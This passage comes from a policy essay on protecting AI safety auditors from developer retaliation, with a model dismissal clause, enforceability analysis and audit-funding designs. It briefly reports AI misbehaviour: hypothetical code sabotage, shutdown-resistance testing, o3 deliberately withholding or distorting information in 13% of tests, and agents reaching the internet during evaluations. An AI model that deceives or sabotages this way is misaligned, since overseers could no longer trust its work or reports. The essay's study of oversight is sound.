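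The two tests give different results when the evidence is mixed. Suppose Larkfield dismisses Tern after a lost laptop and an unwelcome draft, and the arbitrator finds that the draft played some part. The table uses an assumed probability of about 75% for clear and convincing evidence, although courts don't set a number.

| Chance that Larkfield would have dismissed Tern without the draft | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
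|---|---|---|
| 30% | Tern wins | Tern wins |
| 60% | Larkfield wins | Tern wins |
| 90% | Larkfield wins | Larkfield wins |

The contributing-factor test suits auditors better because Tern can rarely prove what Larkfield would have done otherwise. It also covers managers who sincerely believe they dismissed Tern over the laptop but would have overlooked it if the draft had been more favorable. A dismissal rule that copied the word "simply" from Apollo's redaction rule, as Mowshowitz quotes it, would be weaker than either test because it would forbid only dismissals made solely because of a finding.

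Developers might object that an auditor doing poor work could protect itself from dismissal by writing a harsh draft. The developer can defend the dismissal by showing that it would have dismissed the auditor anyway, which is much easier if it raised its complaints before the draft arrived. For example, a written warning in March is good evidence that a dismissal in May wasn't a response to a draft received on 1 May.

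### A model clause

A company's ordinary supplier terms give an auditor very little protection. Under Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), Anthropic can end a contract "for convenience", meaning without any particular reason, and normally with immediate effect. The supplier is paid for the work it has done, but must stop and hand over everything, including unfinished work. Anthropic owns the results, which are confidential, and neither side can make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. These are general supplier terms, and Anthropic's contracts with METR and other evaluators may be quite different, but terms like these would need substantial changes to protect an auditor.

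A replacement clause could read as follows:

1. The developer may end this agreement early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, a new or concealed conflict of interest, a material failure to meet the agreed standard of work, the loss of a required qualification, or a legal bar. It may also end the agreement if it permanently abandons the system under audit.
2. The auditor's findings, questions and reasonable methods, and its contacts with the board or a regulator, must play no part in the decision.
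3. The developer must give written reasons, with the evidence for each and the date on which it first knew of it. It may not later add reasons that it already knew about.
4. The auditor has 30 days to correct any problem that it can correct.
5. A board committee makes the decision. Nobody who develops, sells or manages the audited system may vote.
6. The developer may suspend access immediately to prevent serious harm, but only as far as necessary. The suspension ends after ten business days unless an independent arbitrator extends it. All audit deadlines move back by the same period.
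7. The auditor may complete its current report from the evidence it has and publish it under the usual redaction rules, even after dismissal.
8. The auditor may publish a statement of up to 1,000 words about the dismissal, and the developer must link to it wherever it announces the change.
9. The developer must give any successor the draft report, the test records and the written reasons, and must let the two auditors talk freely.
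10. Within four business days of a dismissal, the developer must tell the public and any responsible regulator the date, the ground and whether a draft report existed.
11. An arbitrator decides disputes within 30 days under the contributing-factor test. If the dismissal was wrongful, the developer pays the full remaining fee and the auditor's legal costs. It may not cite a successor's report on the same question unless it publishes the dismissed auditor's report beside it.

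Several parts borrow rules from company law, including the US deadline of four business days and the UK auditor's right to make a statement. Part 1 matters most, because a developer without a listed reason can't replace its auditor, and nobody has to prove the developer's motive. Part 2 matters when the developer has a listed reason but may be using it as a pretext.

Anthropic's ordinary supplier terms allow 30 days to fix most material breaches, but Anthropic can end a contract immediately if a supplier breaks its confidentiality duties or any of its warranties. One warranty is that no actual or potential conflict of interest exists. Almost any auditor has a potential conflict in a field where most experts know each other, so an audit contract should limit immediate action to suspending the auditor's access.

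The committee in part 5 keeps the decision away from the people whose release the finding threatens. In its accountability report, the NTIA similarly asks whether a company has internal review by an empowered decision-maker not directly involved in the system's development or operation. But a board committee is still part of the company and may care a lot about revenue. It also needs the power to refuse a replacement, because Lennox found that many suspected opinion-shopping dismissals went ahead even though audit committees disapproved of them.

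Suspension is the part a developer could most easily abuse. Ten business days is half of the 20 that an evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, and a release might be only a month away. Moving the auditor's deadlines helps but doesn't delay the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences (treat the missing evidence as a bad sign) when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor could do the same after an unjustified suspension and say so in its report.

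Finishing and publishing the audit matters more than keeping the auditor in its job. Larkfield gains much less from dismissing Tern if it knows that Tern's report will appear either way. Tern might have finished only some of its tests, so it should mark which conclusions in the report are provisional. It would also be safer to keep the test records in a secure system that neither side can alter alone. Tern could then finish its report after losing access to Larkfield's other systems, and Plover could later check Tern's work.

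### What courts would enforce

A clause like this is only as useful as the remedies for breaching it, and courts enforce some kinds of promise much more readily than others. The table shows the likely position in the United States and England, though details vary between jurisdictions.

| Part of the clause | Prospects in court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the remaining fee | Good | Courts routinely award money for broken contracts, unless the sum is a penalty. |
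| Arbitration | Good | Courts generally uphold agreements to arbitrate and the resulting awards. |
| Auditor's right to publish | Fairly good | The auditor can publish first and rely on the contract if the developer sues. |
| Ban on citing a successor's report alone | Fairly good | Courts are more willing to forbid an act than to supervise a continuing duty. |
| Written reasons, public notice and handover | Mixed | A court can order these, but perhaps too late to matter. |
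| Return of the auditor's access | Poor | Courts rarely force two parties to keep working together closely. |

The last row means that a for-cause clause probably can't keep an unwanted auditor inside the company, but it can make dismissal expensive and public. Ordinary damages wouldn't add much expense, because they compensate only for the auditor's loss. If Larkfield owes Tern another $300,000, and Tern saves $240,000 by not doing the work, Tern's loss is $60,000, which is trivial if an early release brings Larkfield $10 million. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so it might have no financial loss to claim.

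The parties could agree on a larger sum in advance, but courts won't enforce one they consider a penalty. American courts ask whether the amount was a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts ask whether it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, so they may give more weight to an auditor's interest in its independence. Courts would probably enforce payment of the full remaining fee in most cases, but probably not a $50 million fine for dismissing Tern.

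The best remedies therefore don't depend on a court acting quickly. Tern's right to publish is the clearest example, because Larkfield would have to go to court to stop publication. A court might temporarily block it if Larkfield could show that the report contained trade secrets, so the redaction rules need to settle most such disputes beforehand.

A contract also binds only the people who sign it. Tern's contract can't require Plover to read Tern's draft, so Larkfield has to promise to put that duty in Plover's contract. Tern's contract can't require a regulator to investigate after receiving notice either, and a member of the public who relied on the audit usually couldn't sue over the dismissal. A law could fix these gaps by placing duties directly on the developer and the new auditor.

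Even a clause that courts would enforce is of little use to an auditor that can't afford a dispute. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could presumably pay for an arbitration. A small evaluator might give up, so part 11 makes the developer pay the legal costs if it loses.

### Three cases

The earlier dates apply in all three cases: Tern's draft on 1 May, the planned release on 1 June and the end of Tern's contract on 31 July.

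#### A real leak after an unwelcome finding

On 6 May, Larkfield discovers that a Tern employee put confidential code on an unprotected server in March, and that a stranger downloaded it in April. Larkfield suspends Tern's access within the hour, as it should. It then gives written reasons and sends the case to its board committee. Tern can secure the server but can't recover the code, so the time allowed to correct problems doesn't help Tern much.

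Tern argues that the draft is Larkfield's real reason for dismissing it. Larkfield's records show that it ended contracts with two other suppliers after smaller leaks. That is probably clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed Tern even without the draft, so the dismissal stands. Tern still finishes its report from the secured records and publishes it before the release, along with its account of the leak. Readers learn both that Tern was careless with code and that it found the safeguards inadequate.

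The case would be harder if Larkfield had searched for leaks only after reading the draft. The search would look like retaliation, but the stolen code would be just as dangerous. The arbitrator should then ask whether Larkfield would have dismissed Tern over the same leak after a favourable report. If so, the dismissal should stand. This result is easier to accept because the public gets the report anyway.

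#### A flawed test that overstated a risk

Tern's draft reports that the model helped with a cyberattack in 40 of 100 attempts. Larkfield's engineers find that Tern's software accidentally switched off the safeguards in 25 of the 100, and that the model helped in all 25. Excluding those attempts, the model helped in 15 of 75, or 20%, which is half the rate in the draft.

This is a serious mistake, and Larkfield is right to insist on a correction. But Larkfield can't dismiss Tern yet, because Tern can fix the mistake within 30 days. Tern repeats the 25 attempts with the safeguards on, and 5 succeed. The corrected total is 20 out of 100, and the final report explains the error.

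Tern still calls the safeguards inadequate, while Larkfield considers 20% acceptable. They now disagree about how much risk to accept, which isn't a ground for dismissal. If Tern had refused to repeat the tests after an independent expert confirmed the error, Larkfield could have dismissed it for non-performance. The clause would then have let Tern publish its report, but it should also let Larkfield publish the expert's opinion alongside it.

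#### A "strategic change of supplier"

On 8 May, Larkfield announces a strategic change of supplier. It says that it wants one company to handle all its audits and that Plover has offered a discount. This may be partly true, since large companies often combine contracts to save money. Under ordinary supplier terms, Larkfield could end Tern's work the same day.

Under the model clause, Larkfield loses because saving money isn't on the list of permitted reasons for dismissal, and Tern doesn't have to prove anything about Larkfield's motives. If the contract had forbidden only dismissals motivated by a finding, Larkfield could have produced a spreadsheet of the savings, and Tern might have spent months looking for an email that mentioned the draft.

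Larkfield could still dismiss Tern, but it would have to announce the dismissal within four business days, admit that a draft existed and pay Tern for the rest of the term. Tern could publish its report before 1 June, and Larkfield would have to show Tern's conclusion whenever it cited Plover's milder one. Larkfield would do better to keep Tern until 31 July and then hire Plover, which the clause allows.

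## How can a developer put pressure on an auditor without dismissing it?

A strong for-cause clause would probably keep Tern in its job until 31 July, but Larkfield would still control much of what Tern depends on, including records, conversations with engineers and the prospect of another contract. It could use any of these to punish an unwelcome finding or to stop Tern from reaching one. Most of these methods also have innocent uses, so banning them outright rarely makes sense, but safeguards can make them easier to detect or less worthwhile.

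### Narrower or slower access

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model occasionally sabotages the code users ask it to write. The developer can limit the number of tests the auditor runs, withhold some records, or deliver records only in the last week of the audit. The auditor may then report truthfully that it found no clear evidence of sabotage.

The table assumes that the model sabotages one task in 500, that test runs are independent, and that Tern recognises every case it sees.

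| Test runs allowed | Chance that Tern sees no sabotage | What Tern can say with 95% confidence if it sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Less than 1% | The rate is below about 0.1%. |
| 1,000 | 14% | The rate is below about 0.3%. |
| 300 | 55% | The rate is below about 1%. |
| 100 | 82% | The rate is below about 3%. |

With 3,000 runs, Tern would almost certainly find the problem. With 300, it would more likely than not find nothing, and that result would rule out only rates at least five times the true one. A careful auditor would call the result inconclusive, but Larkfield could announce that an independent audit had found no sabotage.

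The kind of access an auditor gets also affects what it can find. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators can only send prompts and read the output, from grey-box access, which adds some internal signals, and white-box access, which gives full access to the model. With black-box access to a released model, safety filters can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits can prevent statistically significant results. Internal signals such as the probabilities behind each word make measurements less noisy. Reading the model's written reasoning helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to.

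Limiting an auditor's time has similar effects. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can fix faulty tests and design new ones. This also reduces false alarms, so a developer with a safe model can lose out by restricting access.

If a model scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether its developer made it safer or trained it for the test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that they need training data to find out, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

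OpenAI and Apollo are currently disputing a restriction of this kind. Mowshowitz quotes a November statement in which OpenAI said that the first stage of Apollo's embedded assessment would include access to selected public and unreleased models, training data and evaluation results. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had said that OpenAI interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. The assessment has barely begun, so Apollo can't have been punished for its conclusions, but if Meinke is right, OpenAI has made some conclusions much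 harder to reach.

Readers know about the dispute because Apollo disclosed it. OpenAI agreed to give Apollo "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. Without such rights, an auditor might not be able to tell readers why its report was inconclusive.

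Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse access. In one of the two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an accidentally exposed connection. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests that outside evaluators ran with some safeguards reduced. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

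A public log of access requests and refusals would help readers judge these reasons. Each entry could give the dates of the request and the answer, the kind of material requested, and the reason for any refusal. If Larkfield approved Tern's requests within two days in March but took three weeks after the draft arrived in May, readers could see the change in the log.

The log would take staff time to maintain, and some entries would be sensitive because a request for records of a particular training run reveals that the run took place. Larkfield could publish broad categories first and the details after the model's release, but readers would then get the details too late to influence the release. An auditor could also make unreasonable requests in order to collect refusals. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. This would make the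 log easier to keep but give that person a good deal of control over the auditor's work.

### Action against employees who talk to the auditor

Employees know which records exist and which results worried their colleagues, so a developer can weaken an audit by making employees afraid to talk. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October 2026, say their departure has had this effect. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

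Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also helped investigate it. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. It suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR analyse the records of the attack.

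OpenAI's security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI fired them about a week later. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

Two of the three linked their firing to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

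Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in a staff memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI said it had found a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details,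 according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI had a suspected leak to investigate, and disappearing messages would have made it hard to clear anyone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings, which gave the company more reason to worry about spying. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, criticizes OpenAI but accepts that there may be legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence. Those reasons better explain why OpenAI gave the public so little detail than why, as the researchers say, it never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

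OpenAI announced further work with METR in November, which counts against Korbak and Balesni's fear that the company would use the firings to pull back from METR. Korbak was still dissatisfied, writing that September's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio. By late October, Balesni seemed less sure of the company's motives. He said part of him wished the firing had just been "a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

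The firings could make employees more cautious whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but it is plausible because employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also protect OpenAI, since it could point to the rule an employee broke.

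Larkfield could go further by approving one protected messaging system for conversations between its employees and Tern. It could keep the records where neither managers nor Tern could alter them, and promise not to punish anyone for using the system in good faith. An independent person could open the relevant messages if Larkfield had evidence of a leak. Employees would then have less reason to use Signal, and investigators would have records to check.

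Secrets could still leak through the channel, and Larkfield would discover the leaks more slowly than if it read every message. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might also use the channel in the hope of gaining protection. The law gives employees only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it does not list outside auditors among the recipients.

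### Rejecting or hiring the auditor's staff

A developer that screens an auditor's team can reject the person most likely to find a problem. Reports normally name only the people who did the work, so readers may never learn that the developer rejected someone.

METR has since hired Greenblatt. If OpenAI barred him from METR's next assessment, it could cite its leak investigation. Greenblatt could point to his denial and to his public calls for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Even METR might not be able to tell whether the leak investigation or those public calls mattered more to OpenAI.

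Larkfield could reduce such doubts by screening Tern's whole team, including substitutes, before the work starts, though screening substitutes who may never be needed would take time and money. Larkfield would have to give written reasons for later rejections, and the access log could record how many people it had rejected and on what kind of grounds. The log should leave out names, because a public rejection on security grounds could damage someone's career even if the suspicion was wrong. Larkfield may also have intelligence it can't share with Tern, so an independent reviewer might have to see it instead.

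A developer can put pressure on an auditor by offering its staff jobs, which can be more effective than dismissing the auditor. Larkfield might offer Tern's lead tester a job in the last month of the audit, perhaps because the tester is very good. The tester then has a reason to avoid offending Larkfield, and Tern loses expertise if the tester accepts. Even without an offer, auditors may soften their reports because they hope for one later. The conversations that lead to a job move usually stay private, though the move itself eventually appears on a public profile.

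A cooling-off period, like the 12-month one that California's lawmakers dropped from AB 1405, would delay the new job and so probably make the offer less tempting. But if the job paid four times as much, as in Bak-Coleman's invented example, someone earning $150,000 would give up $450,000 by waiting a year.

Such a rule might discourage good people from becoming auditors in a field that has too few of them. Limiting it to jobs at the developer they audited, and to staff who shaped the conclusions, would reduce the harm. Putting the rule in a law would be safer than putting it in a contract, because competition law can restrict agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff.

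### Heavy redaction and confidential parallel audits

A developer can also limit how much of an auditor's findings readers see. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system produced a 61-page internal report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose those redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The summary still revealed serious flaws, so OpenAI did not use its rights to hide everything unwelcome.

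Readers know to be careful when they see a black bar or a note about missing material. If an auditor can't mention redactions, readers may mistake a shortened report for a complete one. Auditors should therefore be able to state how many passages the developer removed, on what grounds, and whether any of them affected the conclusions. An independent person could read both versions and confirm the auditor's statement. One more person would then know the secrets, and publication might be delayed by a few days, which seems acceptable for most reports.

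Parallel audits are harder to detect. If Larkfield also hires Plover under a confidentiality agreement, it can seek a milder report without ending Tern's contract, or use Plover's private comments to attack Tern's methods. Readers of the report Larkfield publishes could not tell from it that there was another audit.

Requiring developers to register every audit they commission before the work begins would address this. They would list the auditor, the system and the question, and later record whether the audit had finished and where to find the result. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. If auditors also had to register their engagements, Larkfield could not hide an audit without Plover's help.

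Registration could reveal an unreleased model or a new line of research, so some entries might have to stay sealed until release. It might also discourage developers from asking outsiders for quick, informal advice, which is often useful because nobody has to defend a position in public. Exempting informal advice would create a loophole, since Larkfield could call Plover's audit "consulting". A workable rule might require registration whenever an outsider assesses a specific system and gives a conclusion about its risk. The register would still contain some trivial entries, but that is better than letting each developer decide which audits count.

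### Letting a pilot end, and giving the next model to someone else

Non-renewal is especially easy after a short pilot. Larkfield can thank Tern for a valuable exercise and never arrange the second phase, and the only trace will be that Tern's name is missing from the next announcement.

Multi-year terms make this harder, but they commit the developer to an auditor it may hardly know. A pilot is a reasonable way to find out whether an auditor is competent and can keep secrets. As a compromise, the developer could start with a pilot and decide whether to offer a longer contract before the auditor delivers its findings. Larkfield could decide by 15 April, two weeks before Tern's draft. By then it would know whether Tern's staff were careful and well organised, but not how good their report was. If the report was incompetent, Larkfield could still dismiss Tern under the for-cause clause.

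A long contract may give an auditor little protection if it covers only one model. Suppose an auditor, Tern, has a three-year contract to audit the current model of a developer, Larkfield. Larkfield then releases a better model and asks another auditor, Plover, to examine it. Tern keeps its contract, but its work becomes irrelevant. Readers could notice the change of auditor if the new model's system card names Plover, but Larkfield can say it wanted a fresh perspective.

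The contract could avoid the problem by covering Larkfield's most capable model at any given time, including models used only internally. Larkfield would then have to promise Tern access to future systems before knowing how sensitive they will be. Tern might also lack the skills to audit them, for example if the next model's main risks are biological. Larkfield should be free to add a biology specialist, as long as Tern keeps the work it can do.

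### Why future access can matter more than fees

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences current evaluations. In his invented example, an evaluator worries that he will never be "invited back" unless his report is glowing. AEF-1's checklist covers the evaluation that has just taken place, including who paid for it and who controlled it. The developer decides later whether to grant access for the next one, and an evaluator can answer every question in the checklist honestly while worrying about that decision.

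A nonprofit auditor may worry more about losing access than about losing fees. If Larkfield stops paying Tern, a donor can replace the money, but no donor can give Tern access to Larkfield's unreleased models. Some donors may also support Tern because it has that access, so Tern could lose their funding if the access ended.

People who care about safety may feel this pressure more strongly than people who care about money. Suppose Tern's staff believe there is a 25% chance that next year's model will have a far worse problem, which only an auditor inside Larkfield would find. A blunt report this year lowers Tern's chance of being invited back from 90% to 50%, so the chance that the problem exists and Tern is there to find it falls from about 23% to about 13%. A conscientious employee could conclude that the responsible choice is to write a gentler report, but if auditors reason this way every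 year, the public never sees a blunt one.

Some auditors have published critical findings and kept working with the developer. METR's reviews of Anthropic are one example, and its report on the Hugging Face attack is probably a stronger one. The Journal credits that report with laying the groundwork for the first great national panic over AI safety, yet OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than three months later.

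Apollo has also kept its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports their joint finding that OpenAI's o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of tests. Apollo Research's list of its work shows that it was still assessing OpenAI's models in July 2026, and OpenAI invited it inside in November. But the 2025 findings were easier for OpenAI to accept than METR's, because models from Google and Anthropic had similar problems and a new training method cut o3's rate to 0.4%.

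These cases make it unlikely that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely cut off well-known critics. They are weaker evidence about how much access a critic keeps. OpenAI gave METR a narrower scope than it had proposed, and Apollo says its own scope has shrunk, although neither fact shows that OpenAI was reacting to earlier findings. Continued contracts also can't reveal criticism that an auditor left out to win another contract. Researchers could look for such omissions by comparing reports from invited auditors with reports on the same models from groups that had no access to lose. This would work only for released models, because outsiders can't test unreleased ones.

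## Should someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor?

Under a for-cause clause, the developer still chooses its auditor and decides whether to renew the contract. If someone else made those decisions, Larkfield could not replace Tern, and no arbitrator would have to work out Larkfield's motives. Tern would still depend on whoever appointed it, though. The table shows six designs in simplified form.

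| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who may dismiss | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer, through a levy | Regulator | The auditor needs the regulator's goodwill. |
| Random assignment | A lottery among accredited auditors | Central fund | Accreditation body | The accreditation body decides who is in the pool. |
| Pooled industry fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Fund | The fund needs developers to keep contributing. |
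| Audit by a public body | Public body, from its own staff | Taxpayers or a levy | Public body | Politicians control the budget and senior appointments. |
| Selection by an insurer | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | The insurer wants to keep the developer as a customer. |
| Selection by a board committee | Committee | Developer | Committee | Members may want to keep their seats. |

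### How evaluators get their money now

Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its embedded evaluators, directly. But when it announced the partnership in September 2026, it said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that this arrangement differed from the one Anthropic recommended. Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying the work was too urgent to wait for a better system.

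Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is therefore investing in a market where AI developers are the customers. It plans to work for other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so a harsh report on Anthropic could put off future clients. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but that rule doesn't cover fees.

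METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026 will pay for research, risk assessments and incident investigations. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

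Donors can have conflicts of interest too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, received a grant of about $36.6 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the same foundation gave the research group $22.7 million in October 2026.

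Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from a Facebook fortune, but future donations may come from shares in AI companies. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, raises the question of what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it.

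The Next Web warns that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for auditing just when auditing was most needed. That risk probably puts less pressure on an individual auditor than it seems to. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of Larkfield shares, gives away 10% of its assets a year, and gives Tern $5 million of that. If a harsh report by Tern lowers the share price by 5%, the foundation has $50 million less to give away. If it cuts all its grants equally, Tern loses $250,000. Tern would lose much more if the people who run the foundation were close to Larkfield and decided not to renew the $5 million.

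METR's ban on gifts from employees reduces this risk, but it may not cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund that later decides independently to support METR. Having many donors is a useful second protection because no single donor can close the organisation.

An auditor funded by donations still depends on developers for access. In its pilot with several developers early in 2026, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But an auditor that didn't need these companies to invite it back might have been more willing to compare them.

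### A pooled industry fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The plan is modeled on TÜV, the German safety inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865.

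An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide the initial capital. To qualify, an assessor would need strong internal security and a record of testing AI systems by trying to make them fail. The fund would also approve evaluation methods and update them as the technology changed.

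For example, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 basic audits. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, though much of that may go into training people and building tools. So the money for a pooled fund seems to exist, and the shortage of good auditors would probably limit audits more than funding would.

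Under this system, Larkfield couldn't punish Tern by withholding its fee, but it could threaten to stop contributing to the fund. If Larkfield is one of five developers that each contribute $30 million, and it leaves because the fund keeps sending it strict auditors, the fund loses a fifth of its income. The fund might then start choosing more lenient auditors for everyone. Developers could reduce this danger by committing their contributions several years in advance, and a law could remove most of it by making contributions compulsory.

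Koivula and Tlaie would also give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and would penalise companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund may have trouble finding a suitable penalty, because expelling Larkfield would save it $30 million and free it from audits it already disliked. Publishing the assessor's complaint would probably hurt Larkfield more. The fund would also need the developer's agreement to let assessors in.

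### Appointment by a regulator or at random

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in many fields, including finance, nursing homes, organic food and children's toys. In every system they studied where a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor, the auditor needed some form of accreditation. Relying partly on the Gujarat trial, they concluded that accreditation isn't enough and that there would be significant benefits if a regulator or accreditation body chose the auditor, or if a central fund paid it.

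Raji and colleagues also propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board could be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors, and decide whether to require companies to rotate auditors or to bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors subject to PCAOB inspections did better work than those the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. A board could therefore improve audits even while developers still chose their auditors, which makes it an easier first step than changing who chooses them.

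Random assignment would go further by preventing developers from choosing lenient auditors. In the earlier example, a lottery would reduce the lenient auditors' share of audits from about 64% to 50%. But those auditors would still be in the pool, and the accreditation body would have to decide whether they were too lenient to stay.

A lottery can also pick an auditor without the right expertise. If 30 auditors are accredited but only six can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a draw from the whole pool picks an unsuitable auditor 80% of the time. Drawing only from the six would solve this, but the developer also needs a way to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, and in a small pool it could use objections to choose its auditor. If only two suitable auditors are available and Larkfield can reject one without giving reasons, it can decide which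 one gets the job. A developer should therefore have to prove a conflict to the accreditation body before rejecting an auditor, at least until the pool is much larger.

A regulator that picks auditors can match them to the work, but politicians may try to influence its choices. The Trump administration had clashed with Anthropic before April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. A government in a dispute like that could send a hostile auditor to one developer and a friendly one to its rival. Fixed terms for the officials who appoint auditors and published reasons for each choice would help. A lottery offers better protection because politicians can influence it only by changing who is in the pool, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

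### Which audits should public bodies do themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes: aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe or poorly understood, where checking a company's claims was costly, and where auditors handled sensitive information. Private auditors did more where there were many companies or products to check. For example, US authorities leave most radio device auditing to private parties because there are so many different devices.

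From these cases the researchers derived a rule with three steps:

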